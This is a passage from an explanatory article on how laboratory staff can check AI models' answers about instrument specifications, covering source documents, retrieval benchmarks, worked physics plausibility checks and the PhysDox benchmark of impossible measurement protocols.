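Steyvers and colleagues also suspect that models' explanations sound too certain partly because the models are trained on approval, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. They suggest another possible cause, unrelated to approval. Once a model has given an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. For example, a model that has given the wrong pH limit may go on to explain the chemistry behind that limit. The researchers did not test either possibility.

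### What is different in a laboratory

Few studies have asked laboratory researchers how much they trust language models. Zhou and colleagues report a survey of graduate student researchers at the University of Notre Dame in the United States. More than 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at 3 or higher out of 5.

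Zhou and colleagues describe this as moderate to high trust, but 3 is the middle of the scale. If the share was only a little over 30%, most of the students rated their trust at 1 or 2, which suggests considerable scepticism, though a sceptical student can still miss a wrong figure that looks plausible. The survey covers one university and measures the trust students reported, not how they used the answers.

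The people in the experiments differed from laboratory staff in ways that could make errors easier or harder to catch. Laboratory staff usually know more about the subject, and they can look things up, which the people answering trivia questions could not. Manufacturers publish most specifications, so checking one should be easier than checking an answer in Humanity's Last Exam. A person whose own samples are at stake also has more reason to be careful than a participant earning a few dollars.

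However, the participants knew their task was to judge the answers. A technician with a queue of samples is trying to get the instrument running and may read the answer only to find the next step. Current models also make fewer errors than those in most of these experiments. This helps users overall, but someone who has received fifty good answers in a row has less reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

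Laboratories also get feedback that the participants in most of these experiments did not. If a model misidentifies the part causing a missing peak, the peak will probably still be missing after the chemist replaces that part. But a wrong setting can produce results that look normal, as with the filtered sample that made a nearly finished reaction look half finished. And if the mistake is a pressure limit that is too high, the first sign may be a damaged column.

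## Tracing each figure to its source document

A chemist can avoid damaging a column with a wrong pressure limit by first checking the limit in the manufacturer's document. This is the most direct way to check a specification, because the manufacturer sets the figure. It is less useful for operating parameters and can't confirm a diagnosis.

### The order of the check

Librarians have published much of the advice on checking a model's answers. They wrote it for students' research, but most of the steps also work for questions about instruments.

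The first step is to break the answer into claims. The library at Kalamazoo College tells readers to isolate "specific, searchable claims", which it calls fractionation. For example, the sentence "This pump delivers up to 5 mL per minute at 600 bar, so your method will run" contains two figures and a conclusion. A reader can check the figures against the pump's data sheet, but whether the method will run also depends on the column.

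The next step is to leave the answer and consult other sources, which the University of Maryland's *Assess Content* calls lateral reading. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Evaluating AI sources* suggests asking "who can verify this information?", which for a specification is the manufacturer. A dealer's page may have copied the figure from an old catalogue. ZSR Library's *Evaluating Output in the AI Era*, from Wake Forest University, warns that students mistake Google's AI summaries for independent confirmation, when the summaries often restate the source they are checking.

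The reader then has to find the document for the exact product. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory advises its staff to look up a chemical's safety data sheet by the part number on the vendor's website. Readers also have to match an instrument manual to the exact model and sometimes to the software version. The manuals that Chen and colleagues collected for the Lab Engineers benchmark include nine site-preparation guides from Bruker, each for a different series of mass spectrometer. Two Agilent guides in the collection apply only to version 12.1 or later of the company's MassHunter software, so a laboratory with an older version may not find the menus they describe.

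If the question leaves out such details, the model may fill them in. For the University of Cambridge's *Why AI can't write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (2025), staff in a research department asked ChatGPT, with no other context, for a risk assessment of an experiment with hydrochloric acid. It wrote one for a secondary school, giving the location as "School Science Laboratory". The department's safety manager objected that a risk assessment has to be specific. The test was a little unfair because the staff hadn't said where they worked, but people often leave out that kind of information.

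On the right page, the reader should check everything attached to the figure, including its unit, any footnote and the conditions in the column heading. Kalamazoo College recommends then asking what assumptions the question and the model's answer each contain, deciding what is true, and repeating the process for every claim.

Reidy, a research safety specialist at Stanford University, recommended in 2023 treating AI like Wikipedia, as an interesting place to start, and verifying everything independently. Few people have time to do that. The University of Nevada, Reno accepts a simple web search for low-stakes claims, which is more realistic as long as people don't count pressure limits as low-stakes.

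### Which document settles which claim

| Document | What it settles | What to match |
|---|---|---|
| Data sheet | Specifications, such as range, resolution and maximum pressure | Part number, date and the conditions for each figure |
| User manual | How to operate, adjust and maintain the instrument | Model and software version |
| Site-preparation guide | What the room must provide, such as space, power and a steady temperature | Instrument series |
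| Safety data sheet | A chemical's hazards, storage and first aid | Supplier and product number |
| Reference database | Properties of a substance, such as its boiling point | Substance, purity and the conditions of the measurement |

Choosing the wrong type of document wastes time. In one of Chen and colleagues' sample questions, a user worries that changing room temperatures will affect a Bruker autoflex mass spectrometer. The relevant document is the site-preparation guide, but someone worried about bad data might open the user manual.

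Safety data sheets cover chemicals, such as the solvents in a mobile phase. LBNL's guide directs readers to section 2 of a sheet for hazards, section 7 for storage and section 9 for physical properties. It warns that the advice on gloves is often generic and that the sections on storage and reactivity may contain only "No Data", which doesn't mean that there is no hazard. Sheets for the same chemical differ between vendors, so LBNL recommends comparing several.

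A correct hazard rating can mislead if the model doesn't name the rating system. Safety data sheets use the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), in which category 1 is the most severe. The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) rates hazards in the opposite direction, from 0 for the least severe to 4 for the most. A liquid with "a flammability rating of 1" could therefore be extremely flammable under GHS or hard to ignite under NFPA.

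Reference databases help when the question is about a substance rather than a particular product. UC Davis' *Safety Data Sheets (SDS)* lists several, including PubChem and the chemical database of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. *Mining the Chemical Literature* (Stuart, 2023), a set of slides for the American Chemical Society's safety division, describes a question about solids in a container of the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO). Solids in an old solvent bottle can be a sign of explosive peroxides, but the most authoritative source available at the time didn't list DMSO as a chemical that forms them. The solids were frozen DMSO, which freezes at around room temperature.

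### A resolving power of 120,000

An Orbitrap is a type of mass analyser, the part of a mass spectrometer that separates ions (charged molecules) by their mass-to-charge ratio, written m/z. Its resolving power R describes how well it separates ions with nearly equal ratios:

R = (m/z) / Δ(m/z)

Here Δ(m/z) is the width of a peak at half its height. Suppose a chemist wants to separate two ions near m/z 800 that differ by 0.010. A model replies that the instrument has a resolving power of 120,000, so the peaks will be 800/120,000 ≈ 0.007 wide and the two ions will appear separately.

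The chemist picks out the figure, identifies the instrument and opens its data sheet. The data sheet lists "120,000 at m/z 200", so the model gave the right number but left out the condition.

The condition matters because of how the analyser works. Ions oscillate along a central electrode, and the instrument calculates their m/z from the frequency, which is proportional to 1/√(m/z). Heavier ions of the same charge therefore oscillate more slowly. The smallest frequency difference that the instrument can detect depends on how long it records, which is the same for all ions, so it is a larger fraction of a low frequency than of a high one. As a result, resolving power also falls with the square root of m/z:

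R at m/z 800 = 120,000 × √(200/800) = 60,000

The peaks are really 800/60,000 ≈ 0.013 wide, wider than the distance between them, so the two ions will probably merge into one peak. The model's figure and arithmetic were correct, but its conclusion was wrong.

Resolving power also depends on recording time. Halving the time halves the resolving power, so a faster setting on the same instrument would give 60,000 at m/z 200 and only 30,000 at m/z 800. Chemists often need faster settings when a chromatography column delivers each compound for only a few seconds.

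Data sheets can also give resolving power at different m/z values. An Orbitrap rated at 100,000 at m/z 400 has higher resolving power than one rated at 120,000 at m/z 200, because the 120,000 figure converts to 120,000 × √(200/400) ≈ 85,000 at m/z 400.

The square-root rule doesn't apply to every mass spectrometer. In an ion cyclotron resonance analyser, which holds ions in a magnetic field, resolving power is inversely proportional to m/z itself when the recording time is fixed. A figure of 120,000 at m/z 200 would become 30,000 at m/z 800. The chemist therefore needs to know the type of analyser as well as the condition.

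### Software that finds the passage

Retrieval software can do part of this search. To measure how well, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 600 questions and answers using passages from 17 manuals, guides and handbooks. Each answer was based on only one passage. An automatic filter and then ten chemists cut the questions to 300. The team checked whether the software found the passage each question came from. On average, that passage was among the top five results 81.9% of the time.

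Another measure, called nDCG@5, takes the passage's rank into account. If each question has one right passage and the search puts it in place r, the score for that question is

1 / log₂(r + 1)

The score is 1 if the right passage ranks first, 0.63 if it ranks second, 0.39 if it ranks fifth, and 0 if it falls outside the top five. The average score was 0.736. The two averages imply that the right passage came first for between 59% and 68% of the questions. Someone who read only the first result would often read the wrong passage, although other passages may sometimes contain the same information.

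Chemists preferred the answers written with retrieval in 66.4% of comparisons and those written without it in 27.9%, and found both unsatisfactory in the remaining 5.7%. They noted that the answers without retrieval resembled introductory material, while those with retrieval gave the specific steps that laboratory experts need. Two language models that graded the answers also favoured those written with retrieval.

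Scores that measure how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that searches sometimes gave the model irrelevant text, and that general models had already learned much of the material. These scores are also a poor test of specifications. If the reference answer is "The maximum pressure for this column is 400 bar," changing 400 to 600 makes it wrong but leaves eight of the nine words the same. A correct answer such as "Keep it below 400 bar" shares only two words with the reference.

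The chemists' preference is therefore the better evidence, though it doesn't measure accuracy. An answer can be more specific and useful than the other and still contain a wrong figure. The test also favoured retrieval, because the collection contained an answer to every question. A laboratory's own collection may not include the manual for the instrument that has failed.

### Wrong manuals, hidden numbers and broken tables

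When asked a question about GC-MS, the model followed the LC-MS instructions that the search had returned, but Chen and colleagues report that leading models could recognize such conflicts when a person guided them with further questions. A user can check for a conflict more simply by reading the title of each passage's source document.

In another case, the team asked about a vacuum reading of 6.26 × 10⁻⁶ Torr, which appeared only in a screenshot from a webinar on adjusting mass spectrometers. Gemini 3 Pro had turned the images in the collection into written descriptions and copied this number correctly, but the search did not return the description. Its top result was a general passage about instrument standby from a user guide.

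This happened because the software matched passages to questions largely by overall meaning. A passage about the state of an instrument is close in meaning to a question about a vacuum reading, even if it doesn't contain the reading. An exact figure adds little to a passage's overall meaning, but it is often the only part the user needs. Searching the original PDF for the number might not help either, because a basic text search doesn't look inside images.

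Tables cause a different problem. Sobhan and Haque (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation*, point out that ordinary retrieval software loses a table's borders when it converts the page to text. The model may then be unable to tell which heading a value belongs to, especially when one heading covers several columns. If the row for the ZORBAX Extend C18 chromatography column reached a model as "Extend C18 60 40", the text would not show which temperature limit applied at which pH.

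Sobhan and Haque had a language model rewrite each table row as a sentence before the search. They built the system for technical manuals, such as guides to testing circuit breakers and power cables. Two automatic scoring tools rated its answers 94% and 96% for faithfulness, meaning agreement with the retrieved passages. Those scores can't be used to detect a mistake in the rewriting, because an answer based on a faulty sentence would still agree with it. For a single limit, checking the original table is safer.

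A model may also invent an answer when the documents don't contain one. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 models with downloadable weights on artificial documents generated from a database. Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was invented. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers 1.19% of the time, and other leading models did so 5% to 7% of the time. All eleven models that could take in 200,000 tokens invented answers more than 10% of the time at that length.

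A model that was good at finding facts sometimes still invented answers when a fact was missing. In one comparison at 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 answered about 97% of all questions correctly and invented answers to fewer than 2% of the questions about missing information. Qwen3 235B answered about 89% correctly overall but invented answers to more than 20% of those questions. Testing a document assistant only on questions whose answers are in the manual would miss most of this difference.

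Roig works for a company that sells AI software. The study didn't include the closed models that most people use, and its documents were not instrument manuals. But the results suggest that giving a model one relevant manual is safer than giving it the laboratory's whole library.

### Why retrieval helped in one test and hurt in another

LabSafety Bench also tested retrieval, using safety material from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the World Health Organization. Most models became noticeably less accurate, including some of the strongest. The researchers' explanation is that retrieved passages, even correct ones, can draw a model's attention away from important details in the question. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, discusses the result and takes its title from this explanation.

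A question might describe a technician with unsuitable gloves who leaves an open bottle of solvent beside a hot plate. A search could return several accurate passages about gloves. The model might then write a good answer about gloves but leave out the fire risk, which it would have mentioned without those passages.

The kinds of questions asked probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. The questions in Chen and colleagues' test came from individual passages, so finding the right passage meant finding the answer. In a LabSafety Bench scenario, the question already contains the important facts, and the model has to work out what could go wrong. General safety rules may add little to those facts and can hinder the model.

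The studies also measured different things. LabSafety Bench scored accuracy, while the clearest result for the Lab Engineers benchmark was which answers the chemists preferred. Retrieval may have made those answers more specific without making many more of them correct. The software differed too. Chen and colleagues combined two kinds of search and had another model re-rank the results, while the LabSafety Bench team used a standard system. Because all of these things differed at once, we can't tell from the two results how much each one mattered.

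The models in the LabSafety Bench test were already old when the paper came out in January 2026, a criticism made in the commentary, and newer ones may be harder to distract. The commentary suggests having a model answer first, then retrieve documents and reconcile its answer with them, but does not test this.

The Lab Engineers result is more relevant to questions about a pressure limit or a pH range, because the answer is in a single passage. A question about whether a whole set-up is safe is more like the LabSafety Bench scenarios, and attaching many safety documents to it may not help.

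### Citations that don't support the claim

Many chat products now add citations to their answers, which makes checking faster but doesn't replace it. ZSR Library has had students verify citations from ChatGPT for about three years. At first, roughly 30% were completely fake, and another 30% to 40% referred to real publications but contained serious errors. In the most recent semester, fewer than 10% were fake, although citations to real sources still had mistakes such as a wrong author or volume number. These are informal figures from one university's course, but they show that most of the cited documents now exist, so finding one is little evidence that the claim is true.

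The reader has to find the claim inside the cited document. Even NotebookLM, which cites passages, sometimes made statements about the TikTok dispute that its documents didn't support. For equipment, the cited page may describe another model in the same series, or be an application note rather than a specification. A journal article is also weak support, because many published papers name the wrong microscope.

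ZSR Library also tried to automate the check with a published prompt that has a chatbot test a claim step by step. The prompt worked well with small groups, but with more students, its results for the same claim varied between chatbots and between users of the same chatbot. The librarians began to doubt that it saved any time.

### Confidential and outdated documents

A laboratory may not be allowed to upload some of the most useful documents. The University of Liverpool's *Legal, security and data protection* warns staff that giving an AI tool paywalled or university-owned material may breach licensing agreements. Chen and colleagues could not send instrument manufacturers' confidential troubleshooting documents to a cloud service, so they ran models with downloadable weights on their own server.

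A laboratory that does the same should choose its model carefully, because overall accuracy in Roig's tests varied by 72 percentage points between models of this kind. A person who needs only one figure can avoid the problem by reading the confidential manual.

Outdated documents are hard to notice because they look as authoritative as current ones. A document can become outdated when a manufacturer changes a part but keeps its name, or when a software update moves a setting. Old manuals also stay online for years, and a search that ranks passages by meaning does not favor the latest edition. The date and revision number are usually on the first or last page, so a retrieved passage often leaves them out. The right edition is the one that matches the laboratory's hardware and software, which for an older instrument may not be the newest.

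## Testing whether the figures are physically possible

Some wrong answers describe something no instrument could do, so a specialist can reject them without finding the right manual. The specialist puts the answer's figures into a textbook formula and compares the result with what the experiment needs. This takes a minute or two for someone who knows which formula applies, and it works on combinations of settings that no manual discusses. PhysDox, the benchmark of impossible experiments, measures how well people and models notice such problems.

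### A signal that appears at the wrong frequency

An instrument that records a changing voltage measures it at regular intervals. In the muscle recording described earlier, a model recommended 500 samples per second for a signal with frequencies up to 500 Hz. The sampling theorem rules this out because it requires a rate of more than twice the highest frequency, which here means more than 1,000 samples per second.

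At 500 samples per second, the samples fall at times of n/500 seconds, where n is 0, 1, 2 and so on. A 450 Hz wave has these values at those moments:

cos(2π × 450 × n/500) = cos(2πn − 2π × 50 × n/500) = cos(2π × 50 × n/500)

The last step works because a cosine doesn't change when its angle shifts by whole turns or changes sign. The samples are therefore identical to those of a 50 Hz wave, an effect called aliasing. Delgutte's MIT course notes, *Data Acquisition* (1999), give the general rule that a wave of frequency F, sampled at rate Fs, can't be told apart from one of frequency Fs − F.

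The false frequency in this example, 50 Hz, is also the frequency of mains electricity in Europe and many other places, which often leaks into sensitive recordings as hum. Someone who saw a peak at 50 Hz would probably take it for mains hum and filter it out. Aliasing can also make a signal disappear. Delgutte shows that two equally strong waves whose frequencies add up to the sampling rate, such as 50 Hz and 450 Hz here, can cancel out, leaving every sample at zero.

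A filter that removes everything above 250 Hz before sampling would prevent the false frequencies. Delgutte recommends such a filter even when the signal has no high frequencies, because noise usually has them. But here it would also remove half of the signal's frequency range, so the model's advice is wrong with or without the filter.

The one exception to the rule is a signal that lies entirely between 250 and 500 Hz. For such a signal, 500 samples per second are enough, because a peak that appears at 50 Hz can only have come from 450 Hz. Some instruments sample this way on purpose. It doesn't work for muscle signals, which also contain many frequencies below 250 Hz. A specialist therefore needs to know the lowest frequency in a signal as well as the highest before rejecting a sampling rate.

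### A converter with steps larger than the signal

After sampling a voltage, an instrument rounds it to one of a fixed number of levels. An analogue-to-digital converter with B bits has 2ᴮ levels, so an 8-bit converter that covers a span of 2 V has steps of

2 V / 2⁸ = 2 V / 256 ≈ 7.8 mV

Electrodes on the scalp pick up brain signals of a few tens of microvolts. A 50 µV signal is about 1/156 of one step of the converter, so the converter would usually round every sample to the same number and record a flat line. From this calculation, a specialist can reject advice to connect the electrodes directly to the converter without knowing who gave the advice.

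An amplifier that makes the signal 10,000 times larger turns 50 µV into 0.5 V, which covers 64 of the converter's steps, so the converter can then measure it. Such instruments normally include an amplifier, which Delgutte describes as matching a weak signal to the converter. A model's answer may be wrong only because it leaves out the amplifier, and a reader who knows the converter's specification but not the signal's size won't notice.

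More bits also make the steps smaller. With 16 bits, the steps would be 31 µV, still too coarse for a 50 µV signal. With 24 bits they would be about 0.12 µV, fine enough to record the signal without much amplification if the electronics add little noise.

Noise complicates the calculation. *The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing* gives the example of an 8-bit converter that covers 1 V, where 1 mV of random noise is about a quarter of a step. Noise of roughly this size can push a voltage back and forth across the boundary between two levels, and averaging many samples can then reveal changes smaller than one step.

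But this takes a lot of samples. In one of Delgutte's examples, a 13-bit converter matches the signal-to-noise ratio of a 16-bit one by sampling 64 times as fast, so each extra bit requires four times as many samples. Going from 8 bits to 16 would require 4⁸, or 65,536, times as many, and the result would still be too coarse for the brain signal.

Some converters avoid this problem with a sigma-delta design, which moves most of the rounding noise outside the signal's frequency range. Delgutte notes that such converters are common in digital audio and may have only 1 bit. Someone who knew only the formula for the step size would wrongly reject them.

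### An absorbance the instrument can't read

A spectrophotometer shines light of a chosen wavelength through a sample and measures how much comes out. Chemists express the result as absorbance, which is the negative logarithm of the fraction that gets through. A tenth of the light gets through at an absorbance of 1, and one part in ten thousand at an absorbance of 4. In a dilute solution, absorbance is proportional to concentration, so chemists use one to calculate the other.

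Suppose a model tells a chemist not to bother diluting a dark solution because the spectrophotometer reads up to an absorbance of 4. The problem with this advice is stray light, which reaches the detector without passing through the sample. The textbook *Analytical Chemistry 2.1* gives the absorbance that the instrument will then report:

A = −log₁₀[(P_T + P_stray) / (P₀ + P_stray)]

Here P₀ is the power of the light that enters the sample, P_T is the power that comes out and P_stray is the power of the stray light. If stray light is 0.1% of P₀ and the true absorbance is 4, the detector receives ten times as much stray light as light from the sample, and the reading is

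A = −log₁₀[(0.0001 + 0.001) / (1 + 0.001)] ≈ 2.96

The table applies the formula to other absorbances and to a better instrument with 0.001% stray light.

| True absorbance | Light through the sample (%) | Reading with 0.1% stray light | Reading with 0.001% stray light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 2.96 | 3.96 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 3.00 | 4.70 |

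A chemist who trusted the reading of 2.96 would calculate a concentration 26% too low, and nothing on the display would look wrong. A solution 25% more concentrated would read only 0.04 higher. Diluting the solution tenfold would bring its absorbance down to 0.4, where stray light has little effect.

The last column shows why the chemist can't reject the advice without knowing the instrument. *How does stray light influence high absorbance measurements?*, a support page from the manufacturer Shimadzu, has a graph for 0.001% stray light in which readings stay proportional to concentration up to an absorbance of about 4, so the model's claim could be true of such an instrument. The formula shows how little stray light the claim requires, but the chemist still has to look up the instrument's stray-light specification.

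### A metal plate in front of a radar

The radar protocol in PhysDox places a 5 mm metal plate between the radar and the healthy volunteers whose breathing and heartbeat it measures. Suppose the plate is aluminium. A radio wave that enters a metal gets weaker with depth, and the skin depth δ is the distance over which its strength falls to about 37%. The University of Texas at Austin gives the formula in a set of physics notes:

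δ = √(2ρ / (μμ₀ω))

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity, μ is its relative magnetic permeability (about 1 for aluminium), μ₀ is a constant equal to about 4π × 10⁻⁷ in standard units, and ω is 2π times the frequency. For aluminium, ρ is about 2.65 × 10⁻⁸ ohm metres. A radar that works at 77 GHz then has a skin depth of

δ = √(2 × 2.65 × 10⁻⁸ / (4π × 10⁻⁷ × 2π × 77 × 10⁹)) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ m

The skin depth is 0.3 micrometres, so the plate is about 17,000 skin depths thick. Even a layer of aluminium 5 micrometres thick, thinner than kitchen foil, would reduce the wave to less than a millionth of its strength. Michigan State University lecture notes give the general rule that microwaves can't pass through a metal wall.

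This conclusion doesn't depend on precise inputs. At 24 GHz, the lowest frequency in the protocol, the skin depth is about 0.5 micrometres. If the resistivity were wrong by a factor of ten, the skin depth would change by a factor of about three, and the plate would still block the wave. A specialist can therefore use rough values from memory, which is one of the main advantages of this kind of check.

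How well aluminium shields depends heavily on frequency, however. At 50 Hz, its skin depth is about 12 mm, so much of a slowly changing magnetic field from mains wiring could get through the same plate. A model that has learned that aluminium blocks electromagnetic interference might recommend it against mains fields near an electron microscope, where a thin sheet would block little of the field. The plate also has to cover the beam, because the calculation shows only that no useful signal gets through the metal, and some might get around a small plate.

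### How many impossible protocols people and models caught

Liu, Gu and colleagues published PhysDox in June 2026. Its main set has 683 written protocols for measuring signals from the body, such as muscle activity, brain waves, blood pressure and movement. Experts labelled 232 of them valid. Another 74 have a minor issue, meaning the experiment departs from good practice but could still go ahead. The remaining 377 have a fatal violation of one of twelve constraints, including those on sampling rates, converters and blocked signals illustrated above.

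The benchmark tests the ability to detect bad protocols, not how often models write them. The team designed the set to have more than half of its protocols fatally flawed, so this share is not an estimate of how often a model's own advice is impossible. The protocols run to several paragraphs and give far more detail than most real questions do, and nobody carried out the experiments.

Six models labelled the protocols, each prompted in four ways, for a total of 24 settings. Three small groups of people also did the same task. The table shows the percentage of fatal protocols that each group recognized as fatal. GPT-5.5's results are for its best setting, and the last column is the average of all 24 settings.

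| Constraint broken | Protocols | Experts | Non-specialists | GPT-5.5 | All model settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | 67 | 98.5 | 17.9 | 79.1 | 53.2 |
| Frequency range of the sensor | 39 | 94.8 | 12.8 | 87.2 | 57.8 |
| Converter resolution | 27 | 92.6 | 18.5 | 74.1 | 61.0 |
| Signal too weak for the noise | 27 | 96.3 | 55.6 | 70.4 | 34.9 |
| Delay | 27 | 100.0 | 70.3 | 92.6 | 63.7 |
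| Data transfer rate | 27 | 92.6 | 25.9 | 88.9 | 64.0 |
| Position on the body | 38 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 86.8 | 75.0 |
| Clinical safety | 33 | 97.0 | 90.9 | 78.8 | 54.0 |
| Power supply | 27 | 92.6 | 74.1 | 88.9 | 75.9 |
| Temperature range | 27 | 92.6 | 40.7 | 88.9 | 44.0 |
| Impossible accuracy | 27 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| Material blocking the signal | 11 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 100.0 | 93.2 |
| All fatal protocols | 377 | 96.5 | 50.9 | 83.8 | 58.4 |

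Graduate students in engineering and related subjects caught 93.8% of the errors, nearly as many as the experts, although not all of them worked in the fields that the protocols cover. This suggests that the check mainly requires a general technical education. The non-specialists did badly where they needed a formula, catching only 17.9% of the sampling-rate errors, and someone who has never heard of the sampling theorem has no reason to question a rate of 500 samples per second.

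On some other constraints, the non-specialists did better than the average model setting. They caught 88.9% of the claims of impossible accuracy, compared with 47.5% for the models, and 90.9% of the unsafe protocols, compared with 54.0%. A reader without technical training can therefore catch some errors that many models miss, particularly ones that common sense reveals.

The human groups included only two experts, three graduate students and three non-specialists, so one unusually careful or careless person could change a group's result a lot. The experts' 96.5% is for the labels they agreed on after discussing their disagreements, and a specialist reading a protocol alone would probably catch fewer flaws. The comparison is good evidence that trained people can recognize these flaws when they are looking for them, but it can't give a precise rate.

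GPT-5.5 caught 83.8% of the fatal violations in its best setting, while MiMo v2.5, from a weaker family of models, caught 43.2%. The average of 58.4% is therefore a poor guide to how any one model performs. Developers have since released stronger models than GPT-5.5.

### False alarms and the overall score

A model could catch every fatal violation by rejecting every protocol. PhysDox therefore uses an overall score, called macro-F1, that penalizes this. For each of the three labels, it combines precision and recall, the measures that LABSHIELD used for lists of hazards:

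F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A model that labeled every protocol fatal would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 377/683, or 55%, on fatal violations, which gives an F1 of 71%. It would score zero on the other two labels, so its macro-F1 would be 71/3, or about 24%.

The best model scored 53.0, while a simple keyword rule with no understanding of physics scored 43.0. This is a poor result, partly because the score gives the 74 protocols with minor issues as much weight as the 377 with fatal violations. Liu, Gu and colleagues accept that the line between a valid protocol and one with a minor issue can be subjective. A hypothetical model with F1 scores of 80 on fatal violations, 65 on valid protocols and 14 on minor issues would have a macro-F1 of 53. Someone who only wanted to avoid impossible experiments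 would find such a model more useful than its overall score suggests.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. On average, four of the models labelled 20.9% of valid protocols as having a minor or fatal problem. The next table compares three of those models. Each cell gives the percentage of fatal violations caught, then the percentage of valid protocols wrongly flagged.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Majority vote | Tools |
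|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 / 16.4 | 77.7 / 19.0 | 83.8 / 16.4 | 74.8 / 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.0 / 21.6 | 57.6 / 28.4 | 67.6 / 9.5 | 60.7 / 16.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.1 / 24.6 | 73.5 / 24.6 | 79.8 / 31.9 | 65.0 / 8.6 |

When asked to reason step by step, all three models caught fewer fatal violations than when they answered directly, and two also raised more false alarms. With tools, DeepSeek raised almost two thirds fewer false alarms but missed more fatal violations. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers helped Claude catch more fatal violations and raise fewer false alarms, but it still missed about a third of the impossible protocols.

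False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose a laboratory asks GPT-5.5 to check 1,000 protocols, 50 of them fatally flawed and the rest valid. At the rates for its majority vote, it would recognize about 42 of the flawed protocols but also flag about 156 of the 950 valid ones, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be false. People who get that many false warnings tend to stop reading them, so a specialist would still have to do the calculation behind each warning.

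When a model gave the same label each time a question was repeated, that label was right in 79.7% of cases. When its answers were split, the majority label was right in only 45.7%. A split vote is therefore a good reason to work through the figures by hand, though about one unanimous label in five was also wrong.

In the second stage of the benchmark, models had to classify the flaw in a fatal protocol into one of three broad categories. When told that all the protocols were fatally flawed, Claude Opus 4.7 with tools chose the right category 63.9% of the time. When it first had to find the fatal protocols itself, it caught and correctly diagnosed only 41.4% of them. Even 63.9% is modest, because 214 of the 377 fatal protocols are in the signals and sampling category, so a model that always chose that category would be right 57% of the time.

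### How a complete procedure hides the flaw

A reader can easily miss the plate in the full text of the radar protocol. The researchers place three radars 1.5 metres from seated volunteers and record ten healthy adults for five minutes each. Electrodes and a breathing belt provide reference measurements. The protocol names suitable filters for breathing and heartbeat, and three standard statistics for comparing the radar with the references.

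The plate first appears in the equipment section, among minor items such as wires and pliers. In the next section, one short sentence places it between the radar and the subject. The protocol ends with the claim that "electromagnetic shielding" makes the measurements safe and repeatable. Shielding is often good practice, so a reader may take this as another sign of care.

To see why the experiment can't work, a specialist follows the signal from its source. The radar sends out a wave, the chest reflects it, and small movements of the chest change the phase of the returning wave, which is its position within a cycle. A movement of distance d changes the phase by

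Δφ = 4πd / λ

where λ is the wavelength. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so a heartbeat that moves the chest by 0.3 mm changes the phase by about 55 degrees, which a radar can easily detect. But the plate reflects the wave before it reaches the chest. The returning wave then contains information about the plate, which doesn't move.

Later processing can't recover the missing signal, but it can produce a convincing heart rate. The protocol subtracts everything that stays still, which removes the echo from the plate and leaves mostly noise. It then keeps only frequencies between 0.8 and 2.0 Hz and selects the strongest peak. Any peak in that range corresponds to a heart rate between 48 and 120 beats per minute, so even pure noise would produce a plausible result. The researchers would discover the error only when they compared that result with the electrode readings.

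Liu, Gu and colleagues recommend removing the plate. If the researchers want to measure through an obstacle, they should choose a material that radio waves can pass through and check that the returning signal shows real chest movement.

The team calls the underlying problem "scaffold bias", meaning that a model takes a complete, professional-looking procedure as evidence that the experiment is physically possible. Human readers similarly take detail as a sign of truth. To test the idea, the researchers ranked the twelve constraints by how much a reader has to infer. They did this before seeing the models' results. A plate in the beam is explicit because the text mentions it, while a signal too weak for the noise is implicit because the reader has to combine several figures to notice it.

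Models did worse on the implicit constraints. The average model setting's detection rate for violations was 49.6 percentage points below the experts' on the six most implicit constraints, compared with 24.2 points below on the six most explicit. The rank correlation between implicitness and missed violations was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It stayed at 0.76 or above when the team left out any single constraint.

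This is good evidence that models struggle when they have to combine figures, but weaker evidence that a complete procedure misleads them, because a model that couldn't do the physics would show the same pattern. Giving models the same flaw in a full protocol and in a two-line summary would separate the two explanations. Liu, Gu and colleagues point out that the experts did well on all twelve constraints, so the implicit ones aren't inherently too hard to detect. But the models could still have failed either because the polished text misled them or because they lacked the experts' knowledge.

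The researchers also examined the written reasoning of models that missed a fatal violation. They attributed 54% of the failures to attention and 46% to judgment, roughly the difference between overlooking the plate and noticing it without realizing that it ruins the experiment. Asking about specific constraints in the prompt might reduce attention failures but would help less with judgment failures. The team suggests checking each constraint explicitly, searching hardware documents and running software simulations as possible remedies.

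The radar case isn't typical of what models miss. A material blocks the signal in only 11 protocols, and the average model setting caught 93.2% of these, a higher rate than for any other constraint. The low scores on weak signals, temperature ranges and impossible accuracy are more worrying, because those flaws are not obvious even after someone has pointed to the right sentence.

Another published case shows that some fatal violations concern what researchers are allowed to do, not what is physically possible. The protocol estimates blood pressure from the timing of the pulse in healthy volunteers, at rest and during mild exercise, and checks the results against a catheter inside an artery. Such a catheter can measure blood pressure accurately, so no formula rules this out, but the experts labelled it fatal because researchers wouldn't normally be allowed to put one into a healthy person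 for a study like this. The promised average error of no more than 1.5 mmHg after five minutes of calibration is also unrealistic.

The suggested correction is to use a reference that doesn't enter the body, such as an ordinary arm cuff or a continuous finger cuff, or to study patients who already need a catheter. Detecting this flaw takes knowledge of medical ethics and clinical practice, so a physicist could check every number in the protocol and still approve it.

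### Figures that are possible but false

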